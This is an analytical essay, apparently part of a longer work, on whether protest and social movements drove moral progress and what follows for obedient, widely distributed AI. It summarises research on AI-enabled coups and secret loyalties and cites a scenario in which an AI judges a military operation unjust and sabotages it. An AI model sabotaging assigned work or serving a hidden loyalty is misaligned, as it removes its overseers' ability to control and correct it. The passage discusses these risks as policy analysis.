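The best-known count comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who began with 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 (Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extends the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019, all of which tried to remove a national government or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. The first three rows of the table cover the 565 campaigns that had ended.

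| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns do better because more kinds of people can join them. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives or business owners' customers, and governments often fall when soldiers refuse to shoot or businesses change sides. In this account, contest from below succeeds partly by dividing the elite.

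The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributes the later decline mostly to changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied more on demonstrations than on strikes, which governments find harder to ignore. Governments, meanwhile, have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* mentions exceptions in South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh.

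Whether nonviolence itself makes campaigns more likely to succeed is now in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed Chenoweth and Stephan's work and found misreported results, and estimates that changed under modest, reasonable changes of method. They conclude that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence, though they do not claim that it backfires. Breza Race Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib (2026), who both work for organizations that promote nonviolent action, maintain in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that nonviolent campaigns still do better. They object that judging a campaign by whether one leader falls hides slower gains.

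Even the simple success rates are weak evidence about an ordinary movement. Chenoweth counts mass campaigns, so a group that never attracted many people does not appear among the failures. These campaigns also have different goals from movements that try to change a law or an opinion. A successful campaign need not lead to moral progress. Largely unarmed crowds brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979, and the government that replaced him took away many of women's legal rights.

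### What protests changed in the United States

Studies of American protests measure smaller changes, such as a shift of a few points in an election. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests of the 1960s and early 1970s. In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after a wave of nonviolent protest, 48 percent did. Concern about crime and disorder rose similarly later in the decade, as violent protests spread.

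Wasow compared how counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, when the Democrats were the party of civil rights. He counted a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 points. Exposure to protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

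News coverage is the likely link, since few white voters saw a protest in person. Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines and found that nonviolent protests predicted headlines about civil rights, while violent ones were associated with headlines about riots. When police attacked peaceful marchers, the marchers got more coverage, and it was still about civil rights. Organizers knew this and chose Selma, Alabama, for a voting rights campaign partly because it was near television stations in Montgomery.

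For a stricter test, Wasow used rain as an instrument for the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. Rain in the week after the killing, when nearly all the protests took place, was related to the vote that November, but rain earlier or later in April was not. This method implies that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties, compared with less than 2 points in Wasow's ordinary comparisons for the same month. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election without the violence, using an effect of about 2 points, and Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in 75 percent of the simulations. Humphrey's most common winning total was 275 electoral votes, only five more than he needed, so a slightly smaller effect could have left no candidate with a majority.

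The finding may not hold everywhere. The political scientist Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riots moved local voters toward the liberal side on education measures. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was much higher.

Rain has also served to study a conservative movement. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing taxes, the Tea Party held rallies across the country against taxes and government spending. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were equally likely to have rain but stayed dry. In the congressional election of 2010, Republican votes were higher in the dry counties by about 1 percent of the population. For a county of 100,000 people, the estimates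 work out as follows:

1,040 extra Republican votes / 83 extra protesters ≈ 12.5 votes per protester

One person at a rally could hardly persuade twelve others in an afternoon. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies introduced local activists to one another, who then spent eighteen months recruiting and campaigning. Counties with dry weather on the day of the original rallies had about 13 percent more Tea Party organizers in 2010 and about twice as many people at that year's rallies. People in dry districts were also 6 percentage points more likely to oppose higher taxes on large incomes, so the rallies seem to have changed some opinions as well as getting supporters to vote.

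The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) doubts that these estimates are precise. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so he thinks the 2,758 counties are worth only five or ten independent observations. Madestam and colleagues partly answer this, because they repeated the analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008 and never found so large an effect. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* raises another problem, which also applies to Wasow's study. Mellon reviewed 289 studies that link weather to other variables and found 194 ways rain might affect an outcome without changing the size of a protest. The two rain studies are therefore fair evidence that protests can move votes, but poor evidence of how many votes they move.

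Both studies also chose exceptional events. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, come closer to solving this selection problem. They used a database of nearly every American protest from 2017 to 2022, about 110,000 events, and identified 14 waves by sudden jumps in activity. They checked whether opinion changed nationally after each wave began, and whether it changed more in counties with more protest.

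Protests led people to read about the issue online, but this interest returned to normal within two weeks. Effects on policy views and voting intentions were close to zero for almost every wave of protest except the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. The Women's March of January 2017 drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on opinion, so size does not explain the exception. The 2020 result was weaker under some methods, and Floyd's death might have changed attitudes without the protests. The revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds that the 2020 protests led to more legislative activity on racial issues, and that protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent.

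Gethin and Pons mostly measured opinion over weeks or months, while the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage took decades. The early marches for gay rights would have failed their test, since approval stayed flat through the 1980s. Still, their result is the best available guide to what a typical wave of protest achieves soon afterward, which is very little. *Do protests work?*, a 2025 review of the strongest studies, reaches a compatible conclusion, putting the chance that protests work in some settings at 90 percent but finding it unclear how far the results generalize.

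### Movements for worse causes

The Tea Party study suggests that rallies can help a movement whatever one thinks of its aims. The history of slavery, suffrage and race also includes large movements whose aims few people would now defend.

In the 1830s, mobs in cities across the northern United States attacked abolitionists' meetings and printing presses. One mob killed the editor Elijah Lovejoy in Illinois in 1837, and another burned down a new abolitionist hall in Philadelphia the next year. The historian Leonard Richards found that lawyers, merchants and bankers often led these mobs, so many of them were hardly examples of contest from below. The attacks also backfired. Gerrit Smith, one of New York's richest landowners, joined the abolitionists after a mob broke up their meeting in Utica in 1835.

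Women led much of the organized opposition to women's suffrage. A British league founded in 1908 collected more than 300,000 signatures against it, and an American association formed in 1911. These women used the same lawful methods as most suffragists. They claimed to speak for most women, which legislators found useful, but they lost within about a decade.

White Southerners who wanted to take the vote from Black men succeeded. During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops occupied the South, Black men voted in large numbers and won seats in Congress. White paramilitary groups attacked them, and after the troops withdrew from their posts in 1877, Democratic politicians gradually regained full control. From 1890 they rewrote state constitutions to require poll taxes and literacy tests for voting. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about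 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. In Wilmington, North Carolina, an armed white crowd overthrew the elected city government in 1898. Most Black Southerners could not vote again until the 1960s.

The second Ku Klux Klan began in Georgia in 1915, the year of *The Birth of a Nation*, a hugely popular film that showed the first Klan as heroes. The economist Desmond Ang tracked the film's tour of the country and found that lynchings and race riots in a county rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived. Towns with a suitable theater were more likely to get the film, so Ang used theaters built before its release as an instrument, and found that showings increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. This result depends on theaters having no other connection with later Klan support, which is debatable because towns with theaters also had more people and money. Those differences less easily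 explain the sudden rise in violence after the film arrived.

The Klan grew to perhaps four million members. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt matched surviving membership lists to census records and found that members in some cities were better educated than the average American and more likely to have professional jobs. They found little evidence that the Klan drove out Black or foreign-born residents or changed election results. They describe it as a social club with a very effective sales force, whose recruiters earned a commission on each new member. Their findings are compatible with Ang's, because Ang measured the effects of the film and they measured what the organization did once people had joined. A movement can attract millions of people, and make some of them more hateful, without changing the law much.

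### When might contest favor the better side?

Anderson accepts that movements can be regressive. The best defense of contest is that it favors better causes when the excluded can take part, speech is free and violence is restrained. People harmed by a rule can then answer false claims about themselves, and a group cannot win simply by frightening its opponents.

| Worse cause | Could the excluded take part? | Was speech free? | Was violence restrained? | Result |
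|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abolition mobs in the North, 1830s | Partly; free Black people and escaped slaves wrote and spoke | Partly; the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions | Often not | Abolitionism kept growing |
| Anti-suffrage leagues, about 1908–20 | Yes, though most women could not vote | Mostly | Mostly | Women won the vote |
| Disfranchisement in the South, from 1890 | Less and less | Little, for Black Southerners | No | The worse cause won for some seventy years |
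| Second Klan, 1915 to the late 1920s | In the North, yes; in the South, rarely | Mostly, including for the film | Unevenly | Rapid growth, then collapse |

The pattern fits the reply fairly well, and disfranchisement fits it best. But the four cases were hand-picked, so they have the same selection problem, and it is easy to decide that speech was not really free once we know that the wrong side won. The Klan is an awkward case for the reply because free speech helped it. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the main Black civil rights organization, tried to have the film banned and mostly failed.

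The conditions also do not guarantee that the better side wins soon. Between 1998 and 2012 about thirty American states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage, most of them by popular vote, although gay people could campaign freely and there was little violence. Swiss men voted against women's suffrage in 1959 under similar conditions. In both countries the losing side kept campaigning and won within about two decades. Black Southerners, by contrast, lost the means of campaigning along with the vote. The reply is therefore more convincing in a weaker form, which is that open and peaceful contest makes bad decisions easier to reverse.

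Avoiding violence is the most doubtful condition, because slaves in Haiti and Jamaica advanced a good cause by revolting. Wasow's evidence is consistent with this, since Black Americans in 1968 were a minority who needed white voters, while the slaves had no voters' support to lose and no lawful way to object. Violence probably harms a good cause most where peaceful methods are available.

### Who supplied the conditions?

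People with power often provided these conditions. Congress and the army let Black Southerners vote during Reconstruction, and the Supreme Court later declined to protect them when states took the vote away. In 1965 a federal judge ordered Alabama to allow the march from Selma, and President Lyndon Johnson sent soldiers to guard it. Courts also blocked some measures that majorities supported. In 1922 Oregon's voters approved a Klan-backed law that would have closed Catholic schools, and the Supreme Court later struck it down.

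Wealth also helped. Arthur and Lewis Tappan, New York silk merchants, paid for much of the American abolitionists' early printing. But rich people also funded the opposition, so wealth made larger campaigns possible without favoring the better side.

Movements won some of these protections themselves. In 1958 the Supreme Court allowed the gay magazine *ONE* to use the mail after its publishers sued the post office. The judge's order in Alabama came after police beat marchers in front of television cameras and King and other organizers went to court. In these cases, elites made contest safer because people were already taking risks to demand that protection.

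The South after Reconstruction shows how much movements still depended on allies in government. Black Southerners had newspapers, churches and two decades of experience in elections, and they challenged in court the new state constitutions that restricted their voting. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court told Black voters in Alabama that relief from any wrong by the state had to come from the state itself or from Congress.

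## What follows for AI that is widely distributed and obeys its users?

The decentralist argument begins with history and ends with advice about how to build AI. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral progress came mainly from contest.
2. If AI is spread among many users and obeys each of them, contest can continue.
3. Moral progress can therefore continue even if AI has no moral aims of its own.

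An obedient AI here means one that follows its user's instructions within set limits, such as a ban on helping anyone make a bioweapon. It would write a speech against slavery for an abolitionist and one defending it for a planter.

The second premise could mean that people will still be free to campaign, or that their campaigns will still work. The conclusion follows only if it means that campaigns will still work. The British antislavery petitions of 1792 and the Chartist movement were both enormous, but neither got a law through Parliament.

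Obedient AI would probably make campaigning easier. Clarkson had to tour the country to collect evidence and set up committees, while an AI could search shipping records, translate pamphlets and put local groups in touch. It would help a campaign's opponents in the same way. It might also ruin some methods that worked in the past. In 1833 Parliament received about 5,000 petitions against slavery, and MPs could tell that thousands of congregations had gone to some trouble. If one person can produce 5,000 convincing petitions in an afternoon, MPs will learn much less from them.

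### Who argues for something like this?

Several writers defend parts of the argument, but they rest their case on something other than the history of moral progress.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one morality. It borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a quilt from many different pieces. The paper proposes that communities shape the AI they use, within wider social limits, and that many overlapping authorities share decisions about how AI should behave. The company behind the underlying model would keep basic safety rules in place.

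Leibo and colleagues claim that people have historically managed to live together without resolving their deep disagreements. This claim is more about peace than about progress. The United States before the Civil War was a patchwork of this kind, in which a constitutional pact kept the peace by keeping slavery off the national agenda. Leibo and colleagues do allow for coercion, and mention the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation. But they don't explain what caused abolition, wider voting rights or gay rights, so at most they assume the first premise.

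Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, calls a similar idea Plurality, or horizontal alignment. Taiwan's 16 indigenous nations, for example, would each adapt their own small AI models instead of accepting decisions from a government or company headquarters. Tang draws evidence from recent experiments in democracy. *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang's 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, describes how Taiwan responded to a flood of AI-generated scam advertisements. Organizers sent 200,000 random text messages, and 447 people chosen to mirror the population discussed the problem in groups of ten. Within months new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and by 2025 the advertisements were gone.

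This was impressive, but it is a poor model of the struggle over slavery. The government invited citizens to take part, and few people besides the scammers wanted the scams to continue. Tang also proposes rewarding AI for answers that people with opposing views both find reasonable. Such a system might have given a low score to an answer endorsing same-sex marriage in the 1990s, when most Americans did not support it. Giving control to communities also leaves open who speaks for them. In the self-governing community of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men voted three times to keep women out of the assembly.

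Tang (2026) argues in *Reframing Impact Democratization* that distribution is not enough by itself, because people who receive computing power but no say over how their AI behaves have given up "the sovereignty of alignment".

In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, says that the best argument for moral diversity is the danger of every AI thinking the same way, since a shared design flaw could spread through billions of systems. It explicitly does not rest its main case on history. It wants general-purpose AIs to develop differing moral temperaments through disagreement and correction rather than simply obey, while AIs doing surgery or engineering follow strict professional codes.

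*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends obedience on other grounds, arguing that developers can launch an AI that follows instructions, and stops on command, without first solving ethics. The essay concedes that this approach makes power struggles among humans a bigger problem.

None of these writers claims that contest was the main driver of moral progress, so doubts about the history weaken the full decentralist argument more than they weaken these separate proposals.

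### What the powerful needed from other people

Contest often worked because the powerful needed something from the people below them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is true of modern societies in general. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because economies and governments cannot run without human work. States need taxes, labor and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to keep their people reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

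The table applies this idea to the history of slavery. The last column is inference, since no society has yet replaced people to this extent.

| What the powerful needed | How it gave people influence | If AI supplied it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Slaves in Jamaica refused to work without pay in 1831; runaways left São Paulo's coffee plantations in 1887 | Stopping work would cost owners little |
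| Soldiers | French officials in Saint-Domingue freed the slaves in 1793 because they needed troops | Rulers would have less reason to trade rights for military service |
| People to enforce the law | Brazilian army officers asked in 1887 not to have to hunt runaways | Enforcement would not depend on anyone's willingness |
| Customers | Perhaps 300,000 Britons gave up slave-grown sugar in the 1790s | Boycotts would matter less if most people had less to spend |

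The last row depends on what happens to wages. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

The threat of revolt would also weaken. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share the vote because of this threat. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it early. Autonomous weapons could also replace soldiers who might have refused to fire, and Chenoweth's account of why nonviolent campaigns succeed depends on such refusals.

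Most adults in democracies can already vote, so they do not need to threaten anyone to win that right. They might still need leverage to keep it, since many French men in 1850 and most Black Southerners after Reconstruction lost the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could also survive in form while politicians came to rely on AI to decide what to propose and even to find out what the law is.

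On this account, people can lose influence even if every AI does exactly what its user asks. For example, a factory owner may tell one AI to cut costs while a minister tells another to keep order, and the combined effect can be that people lose influence without anyone intending it.

Distributing AI widely would help people argue their case, but it would not give them back their value as workers or soldiers. Better legal briefs would probably not have saved Black Southerners' right to vote around 1900, because the Supreme Court was unwilling to enforce it.

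Automation could also remove some motives for mistreating people. A planter with good machines has less reason to own slaves, but he may still want to keep his neighbors from voting, especially if they want to tax the machines.

The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who see their influence shrinking might use what remains to interrupt that progress. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. If wages are a guide to bargaining power, workers' power might also rise before it falls.

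### Orders that people refused

Elite leadership would survive obedient AI fairly well. A modern Wilberforce could use it to draft bills and count votes, and a modern Grenville to plan how to get the bills passed. Obedient AI is more of a problem lower down, among the people who carry out decisions, because their consciences have sometimes mattered too.

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes two cases of disobedience in the Soviet Union. In 1983 the officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it, although protocol required him to. In 1991 the leaders of a coup ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

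The second example is better than Petrov's, because Petrov was judging a fact as much as making a moral choice. Both cases are famous because the men disobeyed. Soldiers obeyed orders to crush the slave revolts in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica. Human conscience has therefore been an unreliable safeguard, but an AI that always obeyed its commander would remove it altogether.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could let a small group seize power without the many helpers that earlier coups needed. Leaders might openly build AI that is loyal only to them, someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves. Distributing AI widely would help against the third danger but would do little about the first, because an army's AI could obey its commander no matter how many citizens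 had their own assistants.

A decentralist can answer that obedient AI has set limits, and that one of them should be a ban on following illegal orders. That would help, though the rule would need careful drafting. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells a law-abiding AI to build a regiment of AIs that will obey only him and are willing to break the law. If the first AI has no rule against creating lawbreakers, it does as he asks.

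Obeying the law would also not help when the law was unjust. Slavery was still legal in Brazil when army officers asked to be excused from hunting runaways, so a law-abiding AI would have hunted the runaways.

Insiders have also supplied much of the evidence that campaigns needed. Clarkson learned about conditions on slave ships partly by questioning sailors. An obedient AI crew would presumably have kept its owners' secrets.

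### Shame and friendship when AI stands in between

The evidence on honor and contact comes from people dealing directly with other people, so applying it to AI is guesswork. One starting point is Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people will get more of their news and advice through AI, and more of their companionship from it, since AI can offer unlimited patience and affection.

Shame works only if people care what others think of them, as English duelists did. A man whose closest companion is an AI that always takes his side may care less about ridicule. He may also have a poorer idea of what other people think if his AI selects his news.

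On the other hand, AI could make it easier for people to abandon a harmful custom together, as Chinese families did when they pledged to give up footbinding. Assistants could privately ask each family whether it would stop if 50 others did, and announce the pledge only when enough had agreed. An AI with no moral aims of its own could do this if its users wanted to coordinate.

AI could also increase or reduce contact between groups. Translation would let people befriend others whose language they do not speak, while AI companions might leave them less time for other people. Losing casual contact might not matter much, since the average effect of contact in Lowe's review was small. Prejudiced families will still have gay children, whatever AI the parents use.

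Persuasion may be more vulnerable than contact. The Miami canvassers changed minds by starting conversations that voters had not asked for. An obedient assistant would have such a conversation if its user wanted it, but it would also turn a canvasser away if its user told it to. The people whose minds a movement most needs to change may be the most likely to give that instruction.

### AI with moral aims

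MacAskill and Davidson argue that whether AI does the "ethical" thing or the "obedient" one will matter a great deal, because AI will advise leaders, draft laws and run organizations, and because the public has not yet settled what to expect of it. They do not claim that AI should always do the ethical thing. People might come to be horrified when AI helps with something unethical, or they might see it as an extension of the user's will. Companies would then build whichever kind people expected.

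They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave AI companies little choice, but reply that these constraints are fairly loose and that companies' early choices can affect how tight the constraints later become. Some improvements would also cost very little. For example, few customers choose an AI for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, so a company could make it refuse to help with a coup at almost no cost.

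Giving AI moral aims could also backfire. In one of their scenarios, an AI reasonably concludes that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's AI that only follows instructions. To avoid this, they suggest "compromise alignment", in which the people with real power agree in advance on rules for how AI will behave.

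Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous guest author for the research organization Forethought, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* and proposes that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions itself. Developers would first need, among other things, strong evidence that the AI was not secretly scheming. The AI would also need a record of good decisions on less important matters, and it would have to be good at moral philosophy and willing to change its mind.

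Bentham's Bulldog argues that consulting a wise AI would not be enough, because people often ignore inconvenient moral conclusions. Many people decide that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. The history of slavery supports this, since Europeans had heard good arguments against it for centuries.

Condorcet's example is also a reason for caution. He was exceptionally reflective and still wanted to delay emancipation, partly, if Anderson is right, because he was isolated from the slaves and did not have to answer to them. AI that talks with millions of people would be less isolated than he was, but if it made most of the important decisions, it would hold more unaccountable power than any slaveholder did.

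Bentham's Bulldog responds to some of these worries. Governments could require rival companies' AIs to agree before acting, humans could keep control of the solar system, and an early handover could include a legal way to take power back. The essay also treats representative democracy as a kind of handover. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and the essay expects digital minds with political rights to eventually outnumber human voters.

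*ProgressGym* (2024), by Qiu and colleagues, was an early attempt to keep AI from entrenching the values of its own time. It used nine centuries of historical texts to train language models that represent different periods. It also included tests of whether methods for aligning AI could follow changing values, predict the next change, and account for the influence AI and its users have on each other. But texts record the views of people who could write and get their work preserved, and show much less of what slaves achieved by running away, so an AI could learn from them which views came to prevail without learning why.

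### The decentralist reply

Decentralists can reply that AI with moral aims gives moral power to whoever chooses those aims. In the AI Frontiers essay, Tang complains that leading models already "project the values of their makers" and that the people most affected have almost no voice. In 1987 most British people saw something wrong with gay sex. If a company had built a moral AI that year and trained it on respectable opinion, it might have advised millions of people against accepting their gay children.

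Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a truly reflective AI would have seen past the prejudices of 1987. Perhaps it would, but its testers would have shared those prejudices, and they might have taken its support for gay rights as a sign that something had gone wrong and retrained it.

Compromise alignment has a related weakness. It is meant to win agreement from "a broad coalition of those with hard power," which in Britain in 1790 would have included planters and admirals but no slaves. A dissident can at least use obedient AI without first persuading such a coalition.

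The decentralist can also give up the claim that contest was the main driver of moral progress. If contest was one of several necessary causes, losing it could stop that progress, so it would still be worth protecting. Open and peaceful contest also makes bad decisions easier to reverse.

But this weaker claim no longer supports the decentralist's original conclusion. If contest was only one necessary cause of moral progress, the others need protection too, including workers' leverage and soldiers' consciences. Widely distributed, obedient AI does not preserve those by itself.

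Some protections would not require AI to have broad moral aims. Developers could forbid it to help with coups, rig elections or spy on people who organize lawful protests. Governments could also keep people in the police and the army, where refusals to obey orders have mattered most. This would be hard to sustain if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, countries that rely on people for defense fall behind those that do not.
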